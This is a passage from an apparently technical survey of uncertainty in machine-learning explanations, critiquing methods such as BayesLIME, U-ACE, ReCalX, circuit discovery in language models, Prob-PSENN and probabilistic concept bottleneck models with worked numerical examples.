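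The width of the interval follows from the sampling. Each patch is visible half the time, so its 0-or-1 entry has a variance of ¼. If the average weight is π̄, the sample carries information about the patch's score in proportion to π̄N/4. Dividing the estimated error variance s² by this amount gives

variance of one patch's score ≈ 4s²/(π̄N)

The 95% interval is therefore about φ̂ ± 1.96 × 2s/√(π̄N). Halving its width takes four times as many altered photographs, because N is under a square root. With s = 0.1 and π̄ = 0.5, for example, 100 altered photographs give an interval of ±0.055 and 400 give ±0.028. Slack and colleagues also use the formula in reverse, to predict how many more altered images a user needs for a chosen width. For images of the handwritten digit 4, the predicted number ranged from about 200 to 20,000 at the stricter levels, so no single sample size suits every image.

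BayesSHAP uses the same regression, with weights that make its scores converge to SHAP's. To test both methods, Slack and colleagues computed 95% intervals from 100 altered versions of each input and checked how often these intervals contained the scores computed from 10,000 versions. BayesLIME's intervals contained them 91.4% to 97.2% of the time, depending on the dataset or class, and BayesSHAP's 87.9% to 98.4%. These are good results for such small samples, although BayesSHAP's intervals were somewhat too narrow for tabular data and several classes of photographs. Coverage also depends on the prior, and BayesLIME's fell as low as 72.2% when Slack and colleagues used a strong prior that errors were tiny.

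They also report that their methods were on average 53% more stable than LIME and SHAP under small changes to the input. This improvement probably comes from a sampling scheme they used in the test, which picks the altered versions of the input whose outputs the current fit predicts with the least certainty. The error bars cannot be the cause, since they do not change the estimates.

### A narrow interval around a poor fit

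The coverage test treats the best linear fit as the truth. This is the right check for numerical error, but it leaves out whether a linear fit suits the network. Suppose a network gives "woodpecker" a probability of 0.9 if it can see both the red head and the barred back, and 0.1 otherwise. Only four versions of the photograph exist, and if all of them count equally, the best linear fit is

probability ≈ −0.1 + 0.4 × (head visible) + 0.4 × (back visible)

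This fit is off by 0.2 in all four cases. With 10,000 samples, the interval for the head's score is 0.4 ± 0.008. But hiding the head lowers the probability by 0.8 if the back is visible and by 0 if it is not, and the interval contains neither value. A larger sample would make the interval narrower, and it would pass the coverage test because 0.4 is the coefficient of the best linear fit.

SHAP's scores are averages by design, and 0.4 is the average of 0.8 and 0, so it is the correct answer if the user wants that average. But many users will read the score as what would happen if this bird had no red head. For them, 0.4 is wrong, and the narrow interval makes it look reliable.

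BayesLIME can report the misfit, but as a separate number. Slack and colleagues show that as the sample grows, uncertainty about the scores shrinks to zero, while the spread of the error term converges to the misfit of the linear model. In the woodpecker example, that spread stays at 0.2 regardless of sample size. For a fixed sample size, misfit also widens the intervals, because s includes it. In a toy comparison with 25 and 250 samples, BayesLIME's intervals were wider for a curved function than for a straight one. So a narrow interval may come from a good fit or from a large sample, and readers cannot tell which from its width alone.

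A concept bottleneck model with a linear final layer avoids this problem for the step from concepts to raw label scores, because the weights in the explanation are the ones the model uses. Users still need to know how far they can trust the concept scores that go into that layer.

### Concept explanations with noisy scores

Noisy concept scores are also a problem when researchers explain an opaque network in terms of named concepts. The usual approach scores every concept in a set of photographs, fits a linear model that predicts the network's raw label scores from the concept scores, and takes the fitted weights as the explanation. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) uses a method called U-ACE to carry the noise in the concept scores through to these weights.

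The concept scores come from CLIP, a network that measures how well a phrase matches an image, so nobody has to label the photographs. For each photograph and concept, U-ACE calculates

score = cos θ · cos α and noise = sin θ · sin α

The angle θ is small when CLIP scores the photograph as a good match for the concept's name. The angle α is small when the internal activity of the network under study can reproduce CLIP's scores for that concept. If it reproduces them perfectly, α and the noise are both zero. Otherwise, the concept is probably unclear in the photographs or missing from the network.

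U-ACE then averages the noise for each concept over all photographs, calls the result ε, and gives that concept's weight a normal prior with mean 0 and variance λ/ε², where λ is a tuning constant. For a single concept, let A stand for the amount of information that the photographs carry about its weight. The posterior is then normal, with

mean = ordinary weight × A/(A + ε²/λ) and variance = 1/(A + ε²/λ)

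Suppose A = 4, λ = 0.01 and an ordinary regression gives each of two concepts a weight of 1. If the first has a noise of 0.1, its weight becomes 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.45. If the second has a noise of 0.4, its weight falls to 0.2, with a standard deviation of only 0.22, so the noisier concept has the narrower interval. In effect, the prior makes a concept that is hard to measure look like one the network hardly uses. This shrinkage helps with ranking, and Piratla and colleagues rank concepts by mean divided by standard deviation, which here gives 1.8 and 0.9. But the interval does not capture all the uncertainty that comes from noise in the concept scores.

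Their tests support the ranking. In one, a network had learned to separate red and green images from blue and white ones. When the test photographs contained no red, other methods rated green as more important than red, although the network used both equally. U-ACE gave wide intervals, and the difference between the two colours was not statistically significant. Wide intervals are appropriate here, because photographs without red carry almost no information about red's weight.

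In a larger test, Piratla and colleagues took a network trained to recognise scenes and explained its scores for 50 kinds of scene, using 730 concepts. They compared each method's ranking of the concepts with one based on human labels. U-ACE misplaced the 20 most important concepts by 9% of the length of the list on one dataset and 11% on another, compared with 13–19% and 18–41% for three other methods. The error rose to about 40% when they replaced the noise-dependent prior with a standard one, so U-ACE's accuracy depends heavily on that prior. Its lead over other methods is less secure, because one of them reached 12% and 11% with stronger regularisation, although its rankings then differed much more between the two datasets than U-ACE's did.

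U-ACE did worse on CUB's birds. On average, only 1.3 of its ten most important concepts matched the top ten from human labels, compared with 1.7 for a method that learns from labelled examples of each concept. The noise estimates were rough. Their cosine similarity with the actual error rates of concept classifiers was 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement in direction, though two alternative estimates did worse. None of these comparisons measures how often U-ACE's intervals contain the right weight.

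### Errors that every run repeats

Rerunning a method cannot reveal an error that affects every run in the same way. LIME and SHAP ask a network to classify photographs with pieces missing, which look unlike anything in its training set. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, show that networks are often badly calibrated on such photographs, and work out how this distorts the importance of features. They define the value of a set of features S as the drop in the network's average loss when it sees S rather than nothing. With the usual loss for classifiers, this value splits into three parts:

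value of S = baseline bias + information about the label − calibration error

The information is the mutual information between the label and the network's output when only S is visible. The baseline bias depends on the output when every feature is hidden, so it is the same for every S. Suppose it is zero, the head carries 0.5 bits of information with a calibration error of 0.2, and the back carries 0.4 bits with an error of 0.02. Subtracting the error gives the head a value of 0.30 and the back 0.38. The less informative feature would get the higher value on every run.

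Decker and colleagues measured calibration while hiding varying shares of each photograph. For a vision transformer, a widely used type of network, the worst calibration error was 0.262. The standard correction, which divides the raw outputs by one number chosen on intact photographs, raised it to 0.306. Their own correction, ReCalX, chooses a separate number for each level of hiding and reduced the error to 0.008. On a table of electricity data, they then removed the three highest-ranked features and retrained the network. The loss rose by 33% with the corrected ranking and 24% with the original, which suggests that the features ranked highest after correction mattered more. ReCalX also made the attributions less sensitive to small changes in the input for every image network and method tested.

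Their evidence is weaker for explanations of single predictions. They prove a bound on how far miscalibration can move such an explanation, but at 95% confidence the bound on the average squared difference is at least √(8 ln 20) ≈ 4.9. SHAP's scores for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the squared difference cannot exceed 4 and the bound rules out no possible difference. An earlier version of the work, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), reports that corrected explanations agree better with where people look and where the object is. This agreement makes the explanations more plausible to people, but it doesn't show that they describe the network accurately, because a network may really use the background.

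Whether the original attributions were wrong again depends on the target. ReCalX keeps the order of the labels but changes the probabilities, which are what LIME and SHAP explain. The uncorrected scores show how the deployed network's raw probabilities respond to missing patches. The corrected scores are better for measuring how much each feature reveals about the label.

### Circuits in language models

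Similar problems arise in the search for circuits in language models. A circuit is a small set of internal connections responsible for a particular ability, such as completing a sentence with a year later than the one it mentions. Researchers score a connection by replacing its normal signal with the signal it carries on an altered sentence and measuring how much the output changes. They average these scores over many sentences and keep the connections with the highest averages. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) examines where this process becomes unstable.

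They first computed the scores exactly in GPT-2 small, an early language model. From one sentence to the next, a connection's score often had a standard deviation of about half its average. Because the calculation was exact, this variation reflects differences in how much the connection matters for each sentence, not numerical error. Averaging over 100 independent sentences would still give a standard error of only 0.5/√100, or 5% of the average. A faster method that estimates the scores from gradients increased the standard deviation relative to the average, often to more than 100%, in which case the same 100 sentences would give a standard error of more than 10%. More sentences would reduce this error, but not any consistent bias in the gradient estimates.

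Selecting connections makes small differences more visible, because a slight change in an average can add a connection to the circuit or remove it. Méloux and colleagues redrew the set of sentences at random 100 times and repeated the search. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The mean overlap was 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap would share about 72% of their connections.

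The choice of settings could matter more than the choice of sentences. In a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, two sets of settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections for the year task. The circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086, but were about equally faithful, disagreeing with the full model on 20% and 19% of sentences. Readers shown only one circuit would not know that the other existed.

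Méloux and colleagues note that several circuits may explain the same behaviour equally well, in which case even unlimited data would not single one out. But they caution that some of the instability may come from small samples or rough estimates, which better methods could fix. Their experiments also keep the language model fixed, so they don't show whether retraining would produce a different circuit, although other work finds that the features a network learns can depend on the random seed. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 redrawn datasets. This would guard against an unlucky choice of sentences but not an arbitrary choice of settings, since two different circuits could each pass the test under different settings.

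## Prototypes as probability distributions

The distances in a prototype network's explanation depend on which prototypes the network learned in training, although, unlike LIME's scores, they involve no random sampling. Vadillo and colleagues therefore replace each fixed prototype with a probability distribution in their model, Prob-PSENN (probabilistic prototype-based self-explainable neural network). They present it as the first such network to model uncertainty in both its predictions and its explanations.

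### How Prob-PSENN works

Given a small image of a handwritten digit, the encoder produces a list of 20 or 40 numbers, which is a point in the model's latent space. For each of the ten digits, the model learns one Gaussian (normal) distribution over this space. Each Gaussian has a centre and a full covariance matrix, so its spread can differ from one direction to another. To classify an image, the model

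1. draws one prototype at random from each of the ten Gaussians,
2. computes the squared distance δ from the image's point to each prototype,
3. gives each digit i the probability exp(−δᵢ) / Σ exp(−δⱼ), where the sum runs over all ten digits,
4. repeats these steps with new prototypes and averages the probabilities.

Every draw gives a slightly different set of distances, so the user gets a distribution for each distance. A decoder turns the sampled prototypes back into pictures. Vadillo and colleagues suggest showing the nearest samples from the predicted class as reasons for the label, and the nearest samples from other classes as counterarguments. The farthest samples from the predicted class can show other forms of the digit.

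The training loss has three main terms. The classification term is the cross-entropy, averaged over several sampled sets of prototypes. The reconstruction term is the squared difference between each image and its decoded version, which helps ensure that points in the latent space can be viewed as images. The interpretability term is the negative log density of each training image's latent point under the Gaussian for its class. In the experiments, these terms have weights of 1, 10 and 0.05. The encoder and decoder form a variational autoencoder, which adds a standard term that regularises the latent space.

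For a fixed encoder, the interpretability term by itself is smallest when each Gaussian has the same mean and covariance as the training points of its class. The term therefore pushes the Gaussian for 4s to vary as much as the 4s that people write.

### A digit between 4 and 9

Vadillo and colleagues define two kinds of explanatory uncertainty. The aleatoric kind is uncertainty about which class's prototypes best represent the image. They measure it by the overlap between two distance distributions:

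overlap = ∫ min[f₄(z), f₉(z)] dz

The functions f₄ and f₉ are the densities of the distances to sampled 4s and 9s. The overlap is 0 if the two distributions don't overlap at all and 1 if they coincide. With more than two classes, the measure is the largest overlap between the predicted class and any other. Epistemic uncertainty is high when an image is far from all the prototypes. Its measure is the share of the nearest class's training images whose average distance to that class's prototypes is no greater than the new image's. An image with a score of 0.95 is at least as far from those prototypes as 95% of the class's training images.

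A simplified example shows how the two measures behave. Suppose the latent space has 40 dimensions and every Gaussian has a variance of 1/8 in each direction. If an image's point lies at squared distance d² from a class's centre, its distance to a sampled prototype of that class has

mean d² + 5 and variance 1.25 + d²/2

An ambiguous digit might have d² = 5 for the 4s and d² = 6 for the 9s. Its sampled distances then average 10 and 11, both with a standard deviation of about 2. The table compares this digit with a clearly written 4 and a picture of a sandal, treating the distances as normally distributed and assuming the training 4s follow their Gaussian exactly.

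| Image | Average distance to 4s | Average distance to 9s | Overlap | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 4 | 8 | 20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Between 4 and 9 | 10 | 11 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Sandal | 60 | 64 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The measures work as intended on the first two images. The ambiguous digit has a large overlap, 0.80, but is no farther from the 4s than an ordinary training example. However, the overlap isn't the probability of anything about the digit. A user would find it easier to interpret either the share of draws in which a sampled 9 is nearer than a sampled 4, which is about 36%, or the averaged probability of "9", which is 0.38.

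The sandal is not ambiguous between 4 and 9, but its overlap is almost as large as the ambiguous digit's, because distances to sampled prototypes vary more for images that are farther away. To find regions with only epistemic uncertainty, Vadillo and colleagues subtract the overlap from the percentile. This would give the sandal a score of 0.29, although it is completely foreign. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) report a similar difficulty for predictions in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They tested a wide range of methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and none gave two estimates that each tracked only one source of uncertainty.

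In the real model, Vadillo and colleagues show a test digit for which "4" and "9" are the two most likely labels. The two distance distributions overlap heavily, and each class has sampled prototypes that resemble the digit. This explanation is useful whatever one thinks of the measures, because the user can see why the model is uncertain.

### Accuracy, foreign images and rejection

The experiments use small images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), handwritten Japanese characters (K-MNIST) and house numbers in colour (SVHN), with ten classes in each dataset. With 40 latent dimensions, Prob-PSENN classified 99.4% of the MNIST test images correctly, 92.0% of Fashion-MNIST and 96.6% of K-MNIST. An older network with fixed prototypes reached only about 91% on K-MNIST, but the distributions don't explain the gap, because accuracy differed by less than 0.2 percentage points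 on average when Vadillo and colleagues gave fixed prototypes the same architecture and training procedure. On SVHN, Prob-PSENN reached 92.1%, compared with 88.6% for ProtoPNet and 92.2% for ProtoVAE, another network with fixed prototypes. The distributions therefore change accuracy very little, so their value has to lie in the uncertainty they provide.

In one test of that uncertainty, a model trained on digits received images of clothing and Japanese characters. Nearly all of these images had very high percentile scores, while the scores of ordinary test digits were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. The highest-scoring digits were oddly written. These results are encouraging, but clothing and digits are easy to tell apart, and the paper gives histograms rather than a detection rate comparable with other methods.

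A second test rejected every image with a percentile above 0.95 and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy rose to 99.9% on MNIST, 97.3% on Fashion-MNIST and 99.7% on K-MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, the model rejected 17.5% of the images. This cut the mistakes from 8.0% to about 2.2% of all the original images, a drop of nearly three quarters, but about two thirds of the rejected images had been classified correctly. The rejected images were also hard for the older network with fixed prototypes, which misclassified 33% of them and only 5% of the others.

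More images are rejected than the definition of the percentile implies. If test images were as far from the prototypes as training images, only 5% would score above 0.95.

| Threshold | Expected share rejected | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | K-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 6.8% | 17.5% | 19.8% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 3.0% | 9.2% | 11.2% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 5.8% |

The gap is small for MNIST at the lowest threshold and grows quickly from there. At 0.999, the model rejects 58 times as many Japanese characters as expected. Misclassified images account for part of this, since the measure compares each image with training examples of its assigned class, which may be wrong. But the accuracies imply that about 13% of correctly classified Fashion-MNIST images also exceed the 0.95 threshold.

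The likely cause is that training moves the training images towards their own prototypes, because the interpretability term directly rewards this. New images are not moved this way, so they look unusual by comparison. Vadillo and colleagues set aside 10% of the training data for validation, and computing the percentile on those images would probably close most of the gap. Conformal methods, covered in a later section, use held-out data for the same reason. The current score ranks images usefully, but a user who reads 0.95 as "one image in twenty is this unusual" would be wrong by a factor of three or four on two of the three datasets.

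### Rejecting by predictive uncertainty instead

Vadillo and colleagues reasonably argue that a prediction is unreliable if every prototype is far from the image. But they report no comparison with rejecting the images whose label probabilities have the highest entropy. Their rejection results would be stronger evidence for explanatory uncertainty if that method, which uses ordinary predictive uncertainty, did worse.

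There is reason to expect entropy to do well. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared many uncertainty methods on ImageNet. A single network with no special treatment of uncertainty was highly competitive when classifiers could reject their most uncertain predictions, but it was clearly worse than the best methods, such as an ensemble, at recognising images from foreign datasets. The accuracy gains in Prob-PSENN concern the first of these tasks, rejecting mistakes.

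Research on older prototype classifiers points the same way. Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2015), in *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification*, distinguish two reasons to reject an image: it may be ambiguous, or it may be unlike anything seen before. The three certainty measures they adopt, because these had scored best in earlier tests, all take rival classes into account. Two use the probability of the most likely class. The third is the relative similarity

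(d⁻ − d⁺) / (d⁻ + d⁺)

where d⁺ is the distance to the nearest prototype and d⁻ the distance to the nearest prototype of another class. Values near 0 mean that the label is very uncertain. With the average distances from the example, the clear 4 scores 0.43, the ambiguous digit 0.05 and the sandal 0.03, so one threshold would catch both problem images. The percentile catches only the sandal. The ambiguous digit scores 0.53 and passes the 0.95 threshold easily, even though the model gives the other label a probability of 0.38.

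Entropy also has a weakness in this kind of model. The label probabilities depend only on differences between distances, so an image can be far from every prototype and still get a confident label. With prototypes fixed at the centres of the Gaussians, the model would give the sandal a 0.98 probability of being a "4". Sampling the prototypes reduces this to about 0.69, because the difference between the two distances varies widely from draw to draw. So the distributions may also improve predictive uncertainty. A fair test would compare three rules on the same images: the percentile, the entropy of Prob-PSENN's averaged prediction, and the entropy of the version with fixed prototypes.

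### Variety or uncertainty

The learned spread may not be uncertainty at all. A Gaussian that matches the training 4s describes how much people's handwritten 4s vary, rather than uncertainty about what an average 4 looks like. With a variance of 1/8 and 6,000 training examples, the centre of the 4s has a standard error of √(1/8 ÷ 6,000) ≈ 0.005 in each direction, while the learned spread is √(1/8) ≈ 0.35. Four times as many examples would halve the standard error but leave the spread unchanged.

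The classification term favours narrower Gaussians, because prototypes drawn far from the mean cause mistakes, so the learned spread is a compromise between variety and accuracy. But both terms are sums over the training images, so doubling the data doubles both and keeps their balance the same, and the spread still would not shrink.

This matters for the mutual information between the label and the sampled prototypes, which Vadillo and colleagues call epistemic, as one would for an ensemble. The members of an ensemble are rival models, of which at most one is right. Two sampled 4s, one with an open top and one with a closed top, are not rivals, since both are good 4s. Vadillo and colleagues leave a Bayesian treatment of the prototypes to future work, along with distributions over the network's other parameters. The encoder is still a single trained network, so Prob-PSENN does not show how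 the distances would change if the encoder were retrained, which was the original complaint about the woodpecker's head and its similarity of 6.499.

Other researchers are more careful about calling this spread uncertainty. *DAUPNet* (2026), a network that marks out objects in images after seeing a few examples, also gives each prototype a centre and a spread. It uses the spread as a proxy for uncertainty in training, but the paper describes it as "not a calibrated posterior variance". *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) treats the dispersion of data and predictive uncertainty as separate quantities, and "dispersion" seems the better word for what Prob-PSENN learns.

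There is still a reasonable case for the authors' usage. They start from the observation that many sets of prototypes can represent a class about equally well. If the explanation is meant to show how close a digit is to a typical 4, and there is no single typical 4, then a range of distances is more accurate than one distance. This range should not shrink with more data, because people will go on writing 4s in different ways. I would accept this as a defence of showing a range, but not of calling it "uncertainty", since none of the comparisons in the range is mistaken.

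The percentile is easier to defend because it doesn't measure spread. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, explain why distance from the training data can stand in for epistemic uncertainty. Once an unusual image is added to the training set, similar images are no longer far from the data, so the measure falls as knowledge grows. Zhu and colleagues use the distance to the nearest class centre for the same purpose. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, list distance from the training data as one of several established definitions of epistemic uncertainty, and show that these definitions contradict each other even in simple cases.

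*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) supports calling the sandal's percentile epistemic, even though another million digits would not bring the sandal any closer. Young proves that the common definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the kind that more data reduce, conflicts with the common measure, mutual information. In his construction, all training examples come from one region, and a hidden coin toss decides the labels in another. No amount of data from the first region reveals the result of the toss, so the mutual information stays at one bit, but a single label from the second region reduces it to zero. Similarly, a few labelled sandals would help where more digits would not. The argument does not support calling the spread epistemic, because no amount of data would make people's handwriting uniform.

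The percentile also depends on the encoder. Mukhoti and colleagues warn of feature collapse, in which an encoder maps foreign images to the same region as familiar ones, so distance cannot tell them apart. They trained networks on digits and tested them on clothing. Two older designs placed much of the clothing among the digits. A third kept them apart when its layers were constrained so that its output responded smoothly, but not too weakly, to changes in the input. Prob-PSENN's encoder has no such constraint. Its reconstruction term discourages it from confusing different training images, but that term is computed only on training images. Prob-PSENN's good results on clothing and Japanese characters suggest that collapse was rare there, but it may be more common for images closer to the training set.

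Even a reliable percentile would give only the image's rank among the training images of its class, not the probability that the explanation is wrong.

### When the nearest prototype does not decide the label

Prob-PSENN's explanations are easier to trust than those of many prototype networks because it multiplies every distance by the same fixed weight, −1, so in each draw the nearest prototype always determines the most likely label. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2025) points out that most prototype networks are a modern form of the radial basis function (RBF) network, which computes an input's similarity to several stored centres and adds up the similarities with learned weights. The paper shows that if these weights are unrestricted, a weak match with a large weight can count for more than a strong match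 with a small one.

One example is PIPNet, a network that compares image parts. When it was shown a fish crow, its closest match was a feather pattern that correctly indicated a fish crow. But it classified the bird as a common raven because a less similar component, a hooked beak, had a larger weight. PIPNet's weights averaged 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay, so the same similarity counts more toward a blue jay label than a green jay label. A user who reads only the similarities would misjudge the reason for the label, and error bars on the similarities would not help because the user would still be ignoring the weights.

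Their remedy is to give every number in the final step a meaning as a probability. For a species c, each component k has a weight b, and the weights of all components sum to 1. It also has a probability r that the species requires the component to be present, and a detection probability d for the photograph. The score of the species is

Σ b × [r × d + (1 − r) × (1 − d)]

The second product counts the absence of a component as evidence. Suppose the class "woodpecker" uses a red head (b = 0.6, r = 1) and webbed feet (b = 0.4, r = 0). If their detection probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86. An earlier version of the model divided by the total reasoning, so shrinking all the reasoning probabilities by the same factor left the score unchanged, and the model could be completely certain from almost no evidence. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 prevents this.

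The new model identified 87.8% of the birds in CUB correctly, compared with 84.3% for PIPNet. Its accuracy fell to 28.6% without evidence from absent components. The model therefore relies heavily on what a bird lacks. Saralajew and colleagues can justify this mathematically, but it makes the explanation less intuitive than "this looks like that".

The calculation is sound, but it doesn't make the inputs to it reliable. In the version based on distances, the detection probability is exp(−distance/σ), where σ is a learned scale. A value of 0.9 means that the distance is about a tenth of σ. Nobody has checked whether components detected with probability 0.9 are present 90% of the time, and it is unclear how anyone could, because the components have no agreed names. Like Rudin and colleagues, Saralajew and colleagues call such networks only partially interpretable, because of the opaque encoder.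 (Whether people would agree with the encoder about which images are close is a matter for a later section.)

The link to RBF networks also helps explain why many prototype networks can detect foreign images. In an RBF network, every similarity approaches zero far from the centres, so the classes receive equal scores and confidence drops. Prob-PSENN computes its probabilities directly from distances, so it lacks this property and needs a separate measure, such as the percentile, to detect foreign images.

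### Making the explanation steadier

Prob-PSENN shows users that an explanation could have been different. *PINet* (Shin, Bae and colleagues, 2026) instead makes explanations more stable in networks like ProtoPNet, whose prototypes match parts of an image. In these networks, slight noise in a photograph can move a prototype's match from a bird's head to its wing.

During training, PINet processes a blank image alongside each photograph. At the first layer of the encoder, it records where the photograph produces positive activity and keeps the blank image's activity only in those places. The result is a set of rough features resembling those of a noisy photograph. PINet learns a second set of prototypes, called uncertain prototypes, from these rough features. Extra loss terms penalise differences between the rough and ordinary features, and between the uncertain and ordinary prototypes. The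 idea is that prototypes that agree with the rough features will also withstand noise.

Shin and colleagues judge the result with two scores from *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022). Both are based on the labelled bird parts inside a box of fixed size around the point where a prototype matches best. The consistency score is the share of prototypes whose box contains the same part in at least a set fraction of the test photographs of their species. The stability score is how often the box contains exactly the same parts with and without added noise in the photograph.

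On CUB, PINet's stability score was between 73.6% and 77.9% across six encoders, four to nine points above the next best network with each encoder. ProtoPNet scored between 53.8% and 68.1%. With one encoder, ResNet-34, PINet's consistency on clean photographs was almost the same as that of Huang and colleagues' own network (70.9% against 70.6%), but noise reduced it to 52.1% and theirs to 36.2%. Noise also reduced PINet's accuracy less than ProtoPNet's, from 85.1% to 80.4% compared with 79.2% to 69.4%. These are substantial gains in robustness to random noise, but the paper's ablations do not show whether training on noisy photographs alone would achieve the same.

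Roughly a quarter of the matches still change, and PINet does not show which ones. The word "uncertain" in its description refers to prototypes used in training, and the user receives a single set of similarities, as with ProtoPNet. Like other measures of stability, the score can also be high for a useless explanation. A prototype that always matched the same patch of sky would score 100%, because its box would contain no bird part before or after the noise.

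## Uncertainty about whether a concept is present

The concepts in a concept bottleneck model have names, unlike the parts that a prototype network compares. If the model gives "red head" a score of 0.6, a person can look at the photograph and decide whether the head is red, but they can't tell from the score why it is 0.6.

If a branch hides most of the head, every well-trained model might give a score of about 0.6. If the head is clearly visible but the lighting is rare in the training set, five networks trained from different starting points might give 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which also average 0.6. The entropy of the averaged score is 0.97 bits in both cases. All of that entropy is aleatoric for the hidden head, while about 0.43 bits of it are epistemic for the unusual lighting.

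CUB's training labels add to the problem because they are assigned by species, regardless of what each photograph shows. Developers also crop photographs at random during training, which can remove more parts of the bird. A standard model still learns to output 0 or 1 for every concept.

### A distribution for each concept

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, were the first to treat this ambiguity as something a concept model should report. Their model, ProbCBM, represents each concept in a photograph by a Gaussian distribution over a 16-dimensional space. To score "red head", the model

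1. computes a mean and 16 variances from the photograph, using a shared image network and a small module for that concept,
2. draws 50 points z from the resulting Gaussian,
3. compares each point with two learned anchors, z⁺ for presence and z⁻ for absence,
4. averages the resulting probabilities.

The probability for a single point is

P(present | z) = s(a(‖z − z⁻‖ − ‖z − z⁺‖))

where s is the sigmoid function and a is a learned positive number. If a is 5 and the point lies 0.5 from the absence anchor and 0.4 from the presence anchor, the probability is s(0.5) ≈ 0.62.

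The concept's uncertainty is the geometric mean of its 16 variances, which measures the volume of the Gaussian. A concept with a score of 0.6 can have low or high uncertainty. Kim and colleagues needed both anchors because, with only a presence anchor, photographs without the concept had much larger variances than photographs with it, and the volume mostly reflected the concept's absence. A small extra loss term keeps the variances from shrinking to zero by pulling every Gaussian towards a standard normal distribution.

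To predict the species, ProbCBM joins the sampled points for all 112 concepts into one list of 1,792 numbers. A linear layer with weights W maps this list to a point in a 128-dimensional space, and the model compares that point with one anchor per species. Because the layer is linear, it maps the concept Gaussians to a Gaussian for the class. If Σ contains all the concept variances, the class covariance is WᵀΣW, and the model uses its determinant as the class uncertainty. A user can trace doubt about the species to doubt about particular concepts, such as legs that the photograph doesn't show.

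On CUB, ProbCBM identified 68.0% of birds, compared with 67.0% for a standard concept bottleneck model and 67.7% for a version of ProbCBM that used fixed points instead of Gaussians. All three got about 95% of concepts right. As with Prob-PSENN, using distributions hardly changed accuracy.

The volume is a rather indirect measure of doubt about whether a concept is present. Moving a point along the line between the anchors changes its probability, but moving it sideways from the midpoint does not, and the geometric mean weights all 16 directions equally. If one axis ran from anchor to anchor and the variance along it grew 16-fold, the geometric mean would grow by only 19%, because 16^(1/16) ≈ 1.19. The Gaussian is also meant to capture only ambiguity in the data and, like those in Prob-PSENN, comes from a single trained network.

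### Covering part of the photograph

A model's uncertainty should rise when part of the evidence is hidden. Kim and colleagues placed a grey square of 64 by 64 pixels at the centre of test photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, covering 4.6% of each, and counted how often uncertainty increased. It increased for a larger share of photographs with ProbCBM than with three other models, whose uncertainty they measured by entropy: a standard concept bottleneck model, the same model run 50 times with random parts of the network switched off, and a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a list of numbers that may encode more than whether the concept is present. Larger squares and stronger changes of colour raised ProbCBM's uncertainty further. When they sorted the test photographs into ten equal groups by uncertainty, the more uncertain groups had lower accuracy for both concepts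 and species.

This is fair evidence that the measure ranks cases sensibly. But the occlusion test counts only the direction of a change, so a measure that rose by a trivial amount every time would get a perfect score.

In a later test, however, Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues covered random blocks of CUB photographs and found that ProbCBM's uncertainty barely changed (*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, 2025). They also show photographs in which it gives low uncertainty to visually unclear concepts. On a scale from 0 to 1, it gave "grey legs" an uncertainty of 0.09 in one photograph and "multi-coloured tail" an uncertainty of 0.00 in another. It put the probability of each concept at 0.00, although the dataset marks both as present. A standard concept bottleneck model gave 0.50 in both cases.

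Because the labels describe species, low uncertainty about a hidden part may be defensible, but only if the prediction is correct. For example, a model that recognises a crow from its beak can justifiably assign low uncertainty to its having black legs. This defence does not apply to ProbCBM's predictions about the grey legs and the multi-coloured tail, which were wrong even by the species-level labels.

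The examples do not show how common such failures are. For each photograph, Penaloza and colleagues display the concepts about which one of the compared models was most uncertain, which favours cases where the other models look overconfident. They were also proposing a rival method. They generally trained the two stages of ProbCBM jointly, whereas Kim and colleagues trained the concept stage first, and this may explain part of the conflict over occlusion.

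Concept preference optimisation changes how strongly each label affects training. Once the model gives the labelled answer a probability of 0.9, the label has only a tenth of its usual effect on the parameters, so scores are less likely to end up near 0 or 1. In a photograph of a bird with white underparts, covering the bird lowered the score for "white underparts" from 0.71 to 0.53. A standard model's score fell from 1.00 to 0.01, a confident prediction that the concept was absent, although the bird was only hidden. The new method's result is better here, but its measure of uncertainty is 4p(1 − p), where p is the concept score, so it can't distinguish between causes of uncertainty. A score of 0.6 always gives an uncertainty of 0.96, whether a branch hides the bird's head or the training set lacks similar photographs.

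### Correlations between concepts

ProbCBM gives each concept a separate Gaussian, so it doesn't capture how concepts vary together. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a yellow warbler whose yellow primary colour the model has missed. If a user corrects this concept, the score for a yellow crown should rise, but a standard concept bottleneck model leaves it unchanged.

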